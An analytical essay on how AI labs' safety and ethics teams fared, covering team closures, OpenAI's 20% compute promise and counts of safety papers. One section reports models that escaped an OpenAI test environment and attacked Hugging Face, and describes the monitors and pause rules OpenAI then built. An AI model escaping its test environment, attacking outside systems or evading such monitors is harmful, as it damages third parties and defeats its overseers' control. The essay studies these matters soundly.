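OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced his resignation on 23 October 2024, and the team closed at the same time. Quartz reported that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and that other members would join other teams. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that some projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment. OpenAI said in a statement carried by NBC DFW that it supported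 Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry. Another member of the team soon left because they saw no place at the company to continue that kind of work.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which chief executive Sam Altman announced in September 2024, promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team had a distant subject, but it promoted a mission inside the company rather than doing alignment research, so its closure is weaker evidence about how labs treat alignment research.

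| Team and mission | Opened | Closed | Months | Trigger | Official reason | Staff and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment: control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Both leaders resigned | Folding the work into wider research | Some staff moved to similar work, others left |
| AGI Readiness: advise on readiness for AGI | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | Leader resigned | Support for the leader's move to outside research | Economists moved together, others separately; some projects went to Mission Alignment |
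| Mission Alignment: promote the company's mission | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 | Leader took a new role | Routine reorganisation | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness: assess and limit catastrophic risks | October 2023 | July 2026 (disputed) | 33, if closed | Head moved to other work | Closer integration of safety with model development | Senior staff took over separate risks |

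In all four cases, the team's leader left or changed jobs at about the time of the closure or reported closure. A departure can cause a closure, because a team built around one person may have no obvious successor. But a departure can also result from problems the team already had. Superalignment was reportedly short of promised compute before Leike resigned, so the shortage may have led to his resignation, and his resignation to the closure. If so, counting the resignation as a separate cause would understate the effect of the shortage.

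### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness was only partly a long-term team. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that the team would assess models ranging from those it would build in the near future to those with AGI-level abilities. The team's subjects included cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself. Its first head told the US Senate that OpenAI's concerns ranged from near-term risks to longer-term ones (Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*), although Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Starting a New Team to Reduce Risk From Future AI* (2023) emphasized the future in its headline.

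OpenAI moved Mądry from head of Preparedness to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare. A company spokesperson then told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. Decisions about safety governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff with a rotating chair. OpenAI later hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, which suggests that it still considered Preparedness a separate team in February 2026.

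In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

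OpenAI denied the closure on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

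Both accounts say that different people are now responsible for different risks and that Scandinaro no longer leads the work as a whole. The accounts disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. Staff lists and budgets from before and after July would show whether OpenAI absorbed the team into others or only replaced its leader.

Preparedness lasted about 17 months if it ended when OpenAI spread its work across teams in spring 2025, or 33 months if it ended in July 2026. On a third reading, it still exists. Databases can omit this uncertainty. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the closure as fact and does not mention the denial.

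### Teams that worked on present harms

Twitter introduced its team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, known as META, in April 2021. The team studied problems in systems that Twitter already used, such as racial bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including nearly all of this team. Musk attributed the layoffs to the company's losses. Because he cut so much else at the same time, we can infer little about whether the team's subject contributed to its closure.

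Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to their products. It had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other teams and left about seven. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs and while it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. The team worked directly with product designers, and it lost its staff as the products it could have reviewed became more important to the company.

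Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules that product teams have to follow. Both groups dealt with present harms at the same company, so neither the label nor a general change in Microsoft's priorities easily explains why only one survived. On the bargaining view, the office survived because product teams could do without advice more easily than the company could do without rules. The groups also differed in size and in their place in the company, so authority may not be the whole explanation.

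Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring responsible AI closer to its products. OpenAI later described its changes to Preparedness in a similar way. According to press reports, the Meta team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could carry out its ideas.

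| Team and mission | Opened | Closed | Months | Trigger | Official reason | Staff and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ethical AI: study the social harms of AI | 2017 | Not closed in 2021 | At least 38 by then | Dispute over a paper | Misconduct, for one leader's dismissal | Both leaders left; a new executive took charge |
| Twitter's META: find harms in Twitter's own algorithms | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | New owner | Company losses | Layoffs removed nearly everyone |
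| Microsoft's Ethics and Society: apply AI principles to products | 2020 or earlier | March 2023 | At least 26 | Reorganisation, then layoffs | Part of wider restructuring | Most had moved to other teams; the rest lost their posts |
| Meta's Responsible AI: find and reduce harms in Meta's AI | 2019 | November 2023 | At least 47 | Restructuring around generative AI | Bringing the work closer to products | Staff moved to product and infrastructure teams |

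Google's Ethical AI group is the strongest example for critics who think companies dislike research on present harms because it casts doubt on their products. Timnit Gebru, one of the group's two leaders, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct, and put the group under a new executive. The group survived, though Google later moved its responsibility team within the company. The dispute was about the content of the research, and there is no sign that Google would have been more receptive to the paper if it had been labelled long-term.

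### The alignment teams that survived

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, started the company in 2021 with alignment research as part of its purpose. That research was still going on in late 2026, more than five years later. DeepMind's safety researchers were publishing work on how AI agents can pursue the wrong goals by late 2017, and in April 2025 the company set out a long plan for the technical safety of AGI. Its alignment work had lasted more than seven years by then. Both companies have reorganised during this time, so these periods measure how long a research group lasted, even if its structure changed.

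These groups had distant missions and lasted longer than any of OpenAI's closed teams, so a distant mission alone can't explain the closures. But Anthropic is unusual because its leaders believe in the work and would probably protect it under any label. DeepMind is a better comparison because it belongs to a large company with a profitable business of its own, though its founders also took an early interest in the risks of AGI.

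### What the lifespans can and cannot show

One way to include teams that are still alive is to divide the number of closures by the total time for which the teams existed. Three of OpenAI's teams have usable dates. If Preparedness closed in July 2026, they existed for 10 + 16 + 33 = 59 months between them, or 4.9 years. That gives

3 / 4.9 ≈ 0.61 closures per team per year.

| Teams counted | Closures | Combined months | Closures per team-year |
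|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment, Mission Alignment and Preparedness | 3 | 59 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus alignment teams at Anthropic and DeepMind | 3 | At least 213 | At most 0.17 |
| Present-harm teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta | 3 | At least 92 | At most 0.39 |
| The same, plus Google's Ethical AI up to February 2021 | 3 | At least 130 | At most 0.28 |

Among teams that closed, distant-risk teams did so considerably faster than present-harm teams. When surviving teams are included, present-harm teams closed faster. Neither pair of figures is a fair estimate for the industry, because both leave out Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and many similar groups that have survived. Including them would lower the closure rate for present-harm teams too.

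The difference among the closed teams could also be due to chance. If each of the three OpenAI teams is paired with each of the three present-harm teams, the present-harm team lasted longer in seven or eight of the nine pairs. The uncertain pair is Preparedness and the Microsoft team, whose opening date is unclear. Randomly splitting the six lifespans into two groups of three would give a result at least this lopsided 10–20% of the time. Preparedness's end date is also disputed. If it ended in spring 2025, the present-harm team lasted longer in all nine pairs, which would happen by chance 5% of the time.

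Even these percentages overstate the evidence, because they treat the teams as independent. All the closed distant-risk teams belonged to OpenAI, and all the closed present-harm teams belonged to other companies. Something specific to OpenAI, such as its rapid growth or the conflict between its board and Altman in November 2023, could have shortened the life of any team there. The company has also cut products, including its video app Sora, which it shut down after Altman told employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

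Comparing teams within OpenAI avoids that problem but leaves even fewer cases. OpenAI's trust and safety division dealt with the use and misuse of its products. In late 2023 the company gave up looking for a new head of the division and replaced it with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness on assessing the most advanced models, and Superalignment on AI beyond human intelligence. Superalignment, which had the most distant mission, closed first. Preparedness closed second, if it closed at all. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems in July 2026, when it merged safety with research.

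This order fits the idea that distance from products exposes work to cuts. It also fits the bargaining view, since staff who want to release a model need the people who make it safe to release. The trust and safety division complicates both explanations, because it was the closest of all to the products, yet OpenAI broke it up within months of its leader's resignation.

Press attention may distort the record further. OpenAI launched Superalignment with a famous leader and a public promise, so its end was bound to make news, but a company can close a small fairness team without anyone outside noticing. If ten teams of each kind closed, and journalists heard about eight of the distant-risk closures and four of the others, the public record would show twice as many distant-risk closures. A full list of safety teams, drawn up before anyone knew which would close, would avoid this problem.

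### The low priority of responsible AI

Studies of responsible AI workers give a broader picture of present-harm work than a handful of famous closures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do responsible AI work or build AI in companies. About three-quarters of the studies (more than 120) mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

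The studies describe understaffed teams and specialists with little job security. Workers often had to fit their evaluations into product teams' deadlines, which left time only for superficial checks. Leaders also resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the most trouble finding resources. More companies now employ specialists and routinely test for unfairness, but practitioners in recent studies still report that responsible AI has far fewer staff than core development.

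These findings show that work on today's products can be neglected even though its subject is close at hand. They do not show whether alignment research does better or worse, because the studies compare responsible AI with ordinary product development. Interviews supplied the evidence for 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. People who specialise in responsible AI may also see neglect where an executive would see a reasonable choice between priorities.

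March's argument about returns helps explain why work on present harms can be so insecure. A harm may be happening now, while the benefit to the company from preventing it is late and uncertain. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners try to persuade leaders by pointing to long-term gains in customer trust and reputation and to lower legal risks in future. So some work labelled near-term has distant financial returns. This supports the view that organisations neglect distant returns, but it weakens the claim that the long-term label itself puts a team at risk.

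Practitioners had more success when they could point to outside pressure. Several studies found that teams invested more once customers asked for explanations of how a model worked, and that regulation was a strong argument for funding. Both findings fit the bargaining view, though such pressure may preserve the work even if the team closes.

Competition may lead companies to neglect both near-term and long-term safety research. When AGI Readiness closed, Fortune (2024) quoted Brundage warning that companies cut corners on preventing biased and false outputs as well as on preventing catastrophes. If he is right, comparing the two kinds of research will show only a small effect of the long-term label, and most of the loss will appear when safety research is compared with work on new capabilities.

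### When the distant risks arrived

The events of 2026 are a different kind of test, because the risks that one team studied became immediate while the team still existed. OpenAI's Preparedness team had studied cyberattacks, among other risks, since its founding. Models that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face, and within weeks OpenAI had reorganised or disbanded the team.

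Outsiders no longer treated the danger as distant. In a letter dated 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed "an imminent risk". Four days later, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the critical level of cyber capability under OpenAI's safety framework.

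Work on these risks then gained resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved research into more secure computing environments.

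The company also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, which excludes training. This is much less than 20% of the company's total compute, and it is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

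If work on distant risks is more likely to be cut, a team should become more secure as its risks move closer. The research and engineering did get more funding, but Preparedness lost its separate leadership and may no longer exist. The team's fate therefore contradicts this view, although the funding supports it. The case is also better evidence about the effect of the actual time horizon than about the effect of a label, because nobody renamed the team. OpenAI was reacting to an attack and to test results, and the name "Preparedness" had never described purely long-term work.

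OpenAI's failure to monitor the escaped model before the attack is better evidence that treating a risk as distant is dangerous. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab that thinks a danger is further away than it is will postpone precautions, as the earlier example of quarterly reviews illustrates. Managers could make that mistake about any project, whether or not it is labelled long-term.

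If distant subjects protect research, a team should become less secure once its findings embarrass the company, and the timing of the Preparedness reorganisation fits this. But OpenAI would hardly have disclosed the attack, delayed its own models and spent more on monitoring if it had wanted to get rid of inconvenient safety work. It also gave Scandinaro a new job studying AI that improves itself, a subject at least as distant as the old one.

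The timing may also be a coincidence. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already begun merging safety with research in July. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Brockman was building a new leadership team to compete with Anthropic for business customers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist had left, along with the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Because the changes affected both sales and safety, they can't have depended mainly on how distant a team's subject was.

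Salancik and Pfeffer argued that power goes to the people who can deal with a crisis. If so, the attack should have strengthened Preparedness. It may not have done so because security engineers and other researchers could do much of the work the company now needed, such as isolating test environments and watching models for signs of an attack. Three groups received the duty to pause dangerous activity, so none became indispensable.

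Obsolete reported in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI reorganised the Preparedness team, that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group was deciding which safeguards each model needed. The team had therefore lost much of its say over releases well before the reorganisation. The bargaining view depends on this kind of earlier evidence about a team's authority, because inferring the team's weakness only from what later happened to it would be circular. However, this evidence covers only one team at one company.

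The work has continued under the new arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. Supporters of the change can argue that specialists who sit beside the engineers will notice problems sooner than a central team would and get them fixed more easily. The Next Web raised the concern that, while a named team could be held responsible for declaring a model too dangerous, the new arrangement leaves that judgment to people inside the groups that build the product.

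## How much safety money, computing time and publication goes to distant risks?

Labs seldom publish the budgets that would show how much they spend on distant risks, and the dates on which teams closed do not show it either. The most detailed public evidence about resources inside a lab comes from reports of what happened after OpenAI promised a large share of its compute to such work. For most other questions about resources, researchers have had to count papers.

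### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, spread over four years. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many other teams to contribute. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

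The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would measure the 20%. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never found out either. One person familiar with the team's work described several possible readings, which imply very different shares of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
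|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 0.20C | 0.20C | 0.80C |
| 5% every year | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.20C |
| Most of it at the end | 0.01C to 0.02C | 0.14C to 0.17C | 0.20C |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the work almost no compute until mid-2026 and still kept its promise by July 2027. Because C is fixed, the promised amount also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. If its compute grew to 10C, 0.20C would be only 2% of the total.

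Kahn's anonymous sources said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for processors. They said executives also routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, the extra compute that OpenAI's researchers can request for new projects between quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share of compute at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

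Leike described the same shortage when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune also quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety required "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and careful thought at every step. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. We would expect that preference from March's argument, since tests on a current model give quick and clear results. But Altman and Brockman replied after the team had closed, so their reply may not explain why executives had refused the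 team's requests months earlier.

Most of Kahn's sources also blamed politics. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working with the team, and nobody else on it had enough standing in the company to argue for its compute. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, losing Sutskever's support can explain only part of the shortage.

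The long-term label probably helped the team get the promise of compute, since OpenAI justified that promise by the danger of superintelligence, but the label did not get the team the compute itself. We cannot say that the label caused the refusals, because Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams, and researchers outside safety have also had disputes with labs over compute.

### What companies disclose

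In a 2024 letter published on a US Senate website, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. On 1 August, in a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". He did not say how much it had given so far.

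Altman presented this as the promise of the previous July, but its purpose was now broader. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described its work on the safety of ChatGPT as additional. Under the new wording, compute used to filter ChatGPT's answers could count towards the 20%. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise with much less research on distant risks than the original announcement implied.

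OpenAI's vocabulary seems to have changed too. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI still employed people who worked on alignment, so the answer is better evidence of which labels the company used than of how much research it did.

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, listed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither total separates alignment research from training new models or serving customers. If even 1% of the $417 billion went to alignment research, that would be about $4.2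 billion over the life of the leases, more than twice what all the main donors to AI safety expected to give in 2026.

Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. If that reading is right, a company with an unusually long-term mission chose near-term language with investors. This is further evidence that labels depend on the audience, but it does not show that Anthropic spends less on alignment than before.

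A published percentage would mean little without a definition of safety work. Suppose a lab uses 1% of its compute for research on superhuman systems, 4% for interpretability and dangerous-capability tests, and 15% for training its chatbot on human feedback. It could truthfully report a safety share of 1%, 5% or 20%. Human feedback began as a safety technique, so 20% would not be absurd, but most of that compute would go into the product.

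### What three companies published up to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant titles and a first author at one of the companies, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

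| Category | What the research does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improves training on people's judgments, especially where answers are hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translates a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevents failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
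| Power-seeking tendencies | Measures and reduces attempts by AI systems to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Makes models report accurately what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Develops alternatives to today's methods that might be safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Builds misbehaving models on purpose, to study them and test remedies | 1 | 1% |
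| Multi-agent safety | Studies risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limits the harm a model could do if it were misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the papers were about human feedback or interpretability, both of which often have a long-term rationale. CriticGPT, for example, would count as human feedback research, and its developers justified it partly by the difficulty of supervising superhuman AI.

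The figure of zero for multi-agent safety is too low. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed papers like it, for instance because their titles lacked the right keywords.

These counts are now out of date. Since mid-2024, OpenAI has published accounts of its Codex reviewer and of how it monitors its models. The monitoring work belongs to the "control" category, which was empty in 2024. DeepMind has published its plan for AGI safety. Anthropic, which had produced most of the interpretability papers, announced more interpretability work that spring and also studied the values its model Claude expresses in use.

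### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered three ways a company could benefit from each kind of research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, help in complying with regulation, and a more useful product.

| Category | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that break the law | Very large, because models follow requests better |
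| Interpretability | Little effect on customers, but attracts researchers | Could help with rules on explaining decisions, or encourage stricter ones | Indirect but possibly large |
| Robustness | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed in fields such as surgery and driving | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | Supports claims that a model is safe | Governments increasingly require them | May show how to make models more capable |
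| Safety by design | Little public attention | Too early for rules to require it | Unlikely to help current products |
| Model organisms | Could alarm the public | Could lead to new rules or legal liability | Small, because the models are simple |

The categories with the most papers tend to have the strongest incentives. Honest AI is an exception, with only three papers even though it would make products more dependable. The same researchers counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

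Delaney and colleagues left out the values of a company's leaders and staff because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between kinds of safety research. The omission matters most for interpretability. They suggest that the number of papers on it may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all companies share.

Delaney and colleagues' human feedback category includes methods that were already in use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. They expected companies to concentrate on the methods already in use, "because pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". Researchers can present both kinds as preparation for superhuman AI. If the prediction is right, companies choose between them based on how soon they expect results and how likely success is, and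 sharing a long-term label with the established methods does little to help debate.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them. The timing of the risk is only one obstacle to work on model organisms. A company that builds a deceptive model may also alarm the public, and if a later product fails, a court may find that the company knew of the danger.

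### From bias to alignment

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a later study by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, covered a wider range of harms. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared all five with six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of language models, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

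Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Their attention to bias and other problems of systems already in use had declined. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics still studied ethics and bias in generative AI.

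They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. Matching papers made up only 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how much of the work on each subject came from companies.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
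| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 13% |

These are all present problems, but companies did far more than their usual share of the work on accuracy and less than half their usual share on medicine and misinformation. A chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. They gain less from showing that their product helps people spread lies. However, the counts are small and keywords can mislead. The keywords for behaviour included "reward-hacking" (exploiting flaws in a training goal), which is a standard topic in alignment.

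Some research on bias may have continued under a different category. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be shaped before release, where earlier researchers would have measured its effects on groups of people. A project described this way could count as alignment. But the content of the research often changes too. For example, a test of a model's personality does not measure whether a hospital's system treats patients unfairly.

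Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy concerned with existential risk. Their data can't separate the two, because an executive who funds alignment to improve a chatbot might fund the same papers as one who fears superintelligence.

### Safety overtakes ethics at conferences

A much larger study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), traced the growth of safety research across 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are on machine learning or language processing, and three are on ethics and society. A language model screened each title and abstract for papers mainly about safety or ethics, and a second, more detailed reading confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

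Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers grew more slowly, from 318 to 1,213, and roughly kept their share, which was 6.0% in 2025. Safety's lead was wider at the seven technical conferences, where safety papers made up 6.4% of the total and ethics papers 4.2%.

Silva and Oduro tested the classification by repeating it on samples with a second model. Where the two models disagreed, one of the researchers judged the paper, and agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. The definition of safety is a greater source of uncertainty. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. Few highly capable systems existed in 2020, so some of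 the growth reflects there being more of them to study.

Safety's share of papers grows much more slowly under a broader definition. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from leading technical conferences and counted discrimination, harmful content and misinformation as safety topics. They found that safety rose only from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers at technical conferences add up to a similar share for 2025, 10.6%.

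Both studies classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so their results partly reflect how researchers describe their work. As safety became better known and donors offered more money for it, some researchers may have started calling studies of hostile inputs "safety" instead of "security". If so, part of the growth is relabelling. The studies can't show how much, because nobody compared papers with the same content and different descriptions.

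These counts also include all authors, most of whom do not work at AI companies. They show that the field rewards safety papers more than it used to, which could help a lab's safety team recruit, but not that labs pay for more of this research.

### Why the totals do not isolate the label

Publication counts seem to give mixed evidence on whether distant risks attract effort. Companies have moved towards alignment and safety has overtaken ethics at conferences, but very few papers cover the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. In Silva and Oduro's data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Another three were about model organisms and 19 about multi-agent safety. Interpretability, deliberate attacks on models and alignment training accounted for 72% of the papers.

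The conflict mostly disappears when we separate why research is done from how it is used. Much alignment work is done for long-term reasons but also improves products. The two company studies include work done for long-term reasons and work done for near-term reasons, and in each group some of the work improves products and some does not.

| | Helps current products | Does little for current products |
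|---|---|---|
| **Usual reason is a distant risk** | Human feedback: 31 of 80 company papers | Model organisms and safety by design: 3 of 80 |
| **Usual reason is a present harm** | Accuracy: 24 company papers | Misinformation: 8 company papers |

The top row comes from Delaney and colleagues and the bottom row from Strauss and colleagues, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In both rows, companies published more where the work helped their products. The bargaining view predicts this, because product teams need research they can use. It is also consistent with March's argument, since such research brings returns sooner.

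The scarcity of research on AI's harms to mental health and thinking skills also suggests that harms don't attract research just because they are near-term. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about ten papers on these subjects among roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. These harms affect people who use AI today, yet they received less attention than any other area in the study.

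Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for such priorities:

- Companies have to deal with harms that the law already covers.
- They prefer work that makes a product more useful or more trusted.
- Violent text is easier to identify than a gradual decline in someone's thinking.
- Researchers choose problems on which they expect quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the companies' research agenda.

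They say the list relies heavily on their own perception. But three of the reasons would also work against research on distant risks. Nobody can yet observe a failure of a superhuman system, progress on preventing one may be slow, and few laws require such work. A team with those disadvantages would struggle under any label, but it might benefit if its research also had a nearer-term use. Research on deception in future systems is easier to justify when the same method detects a current model lying to a customer.

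None of the studies compares projects that differ only in their label, so neither a rise in alignment papers nor the scarcity of papers on model organisms proves whether the long-term label protects work or harms it.

### Unpublished work and the cost of a paper

Even if every paper were classified correctly, paper counts would be weak evidence of how a lab divides its budget. A theoretical paper may need almost no compute, while a single experiment on a large model can use thousands of processors. Suppose one team publishes ten theoretical papers using 0.1% of a lab's compute, and another publishes two papers on training large models using 5%. The first team wrote five-sixths of the two teams' papers with one-fiftieth of the compute the second team used.

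A team can publish papers while short of compute. In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The team would have looked productive by paper count, but one of Kahn's sources said that lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Papers also appear late. OpenAI released the CriticGPT paper in June 2024, the month after it dissolved the team.

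Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. It could teach attackers how to get round a safeguard, or help competitors build better models. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished because attackers could use it, whereas interpretability research is fairly safe to publish and helps with hiring. If a lab ran 20 projects in each area and published a quarter of the robustness work and three-quarters of the interpretability work, outsiders would see 5 robustness papers and 15 interpretability papers.

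Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and also point to its move from pure research to developing Gemini models. Holding papers back would not change how much safety research is done, but the move towards products might well reduce it.

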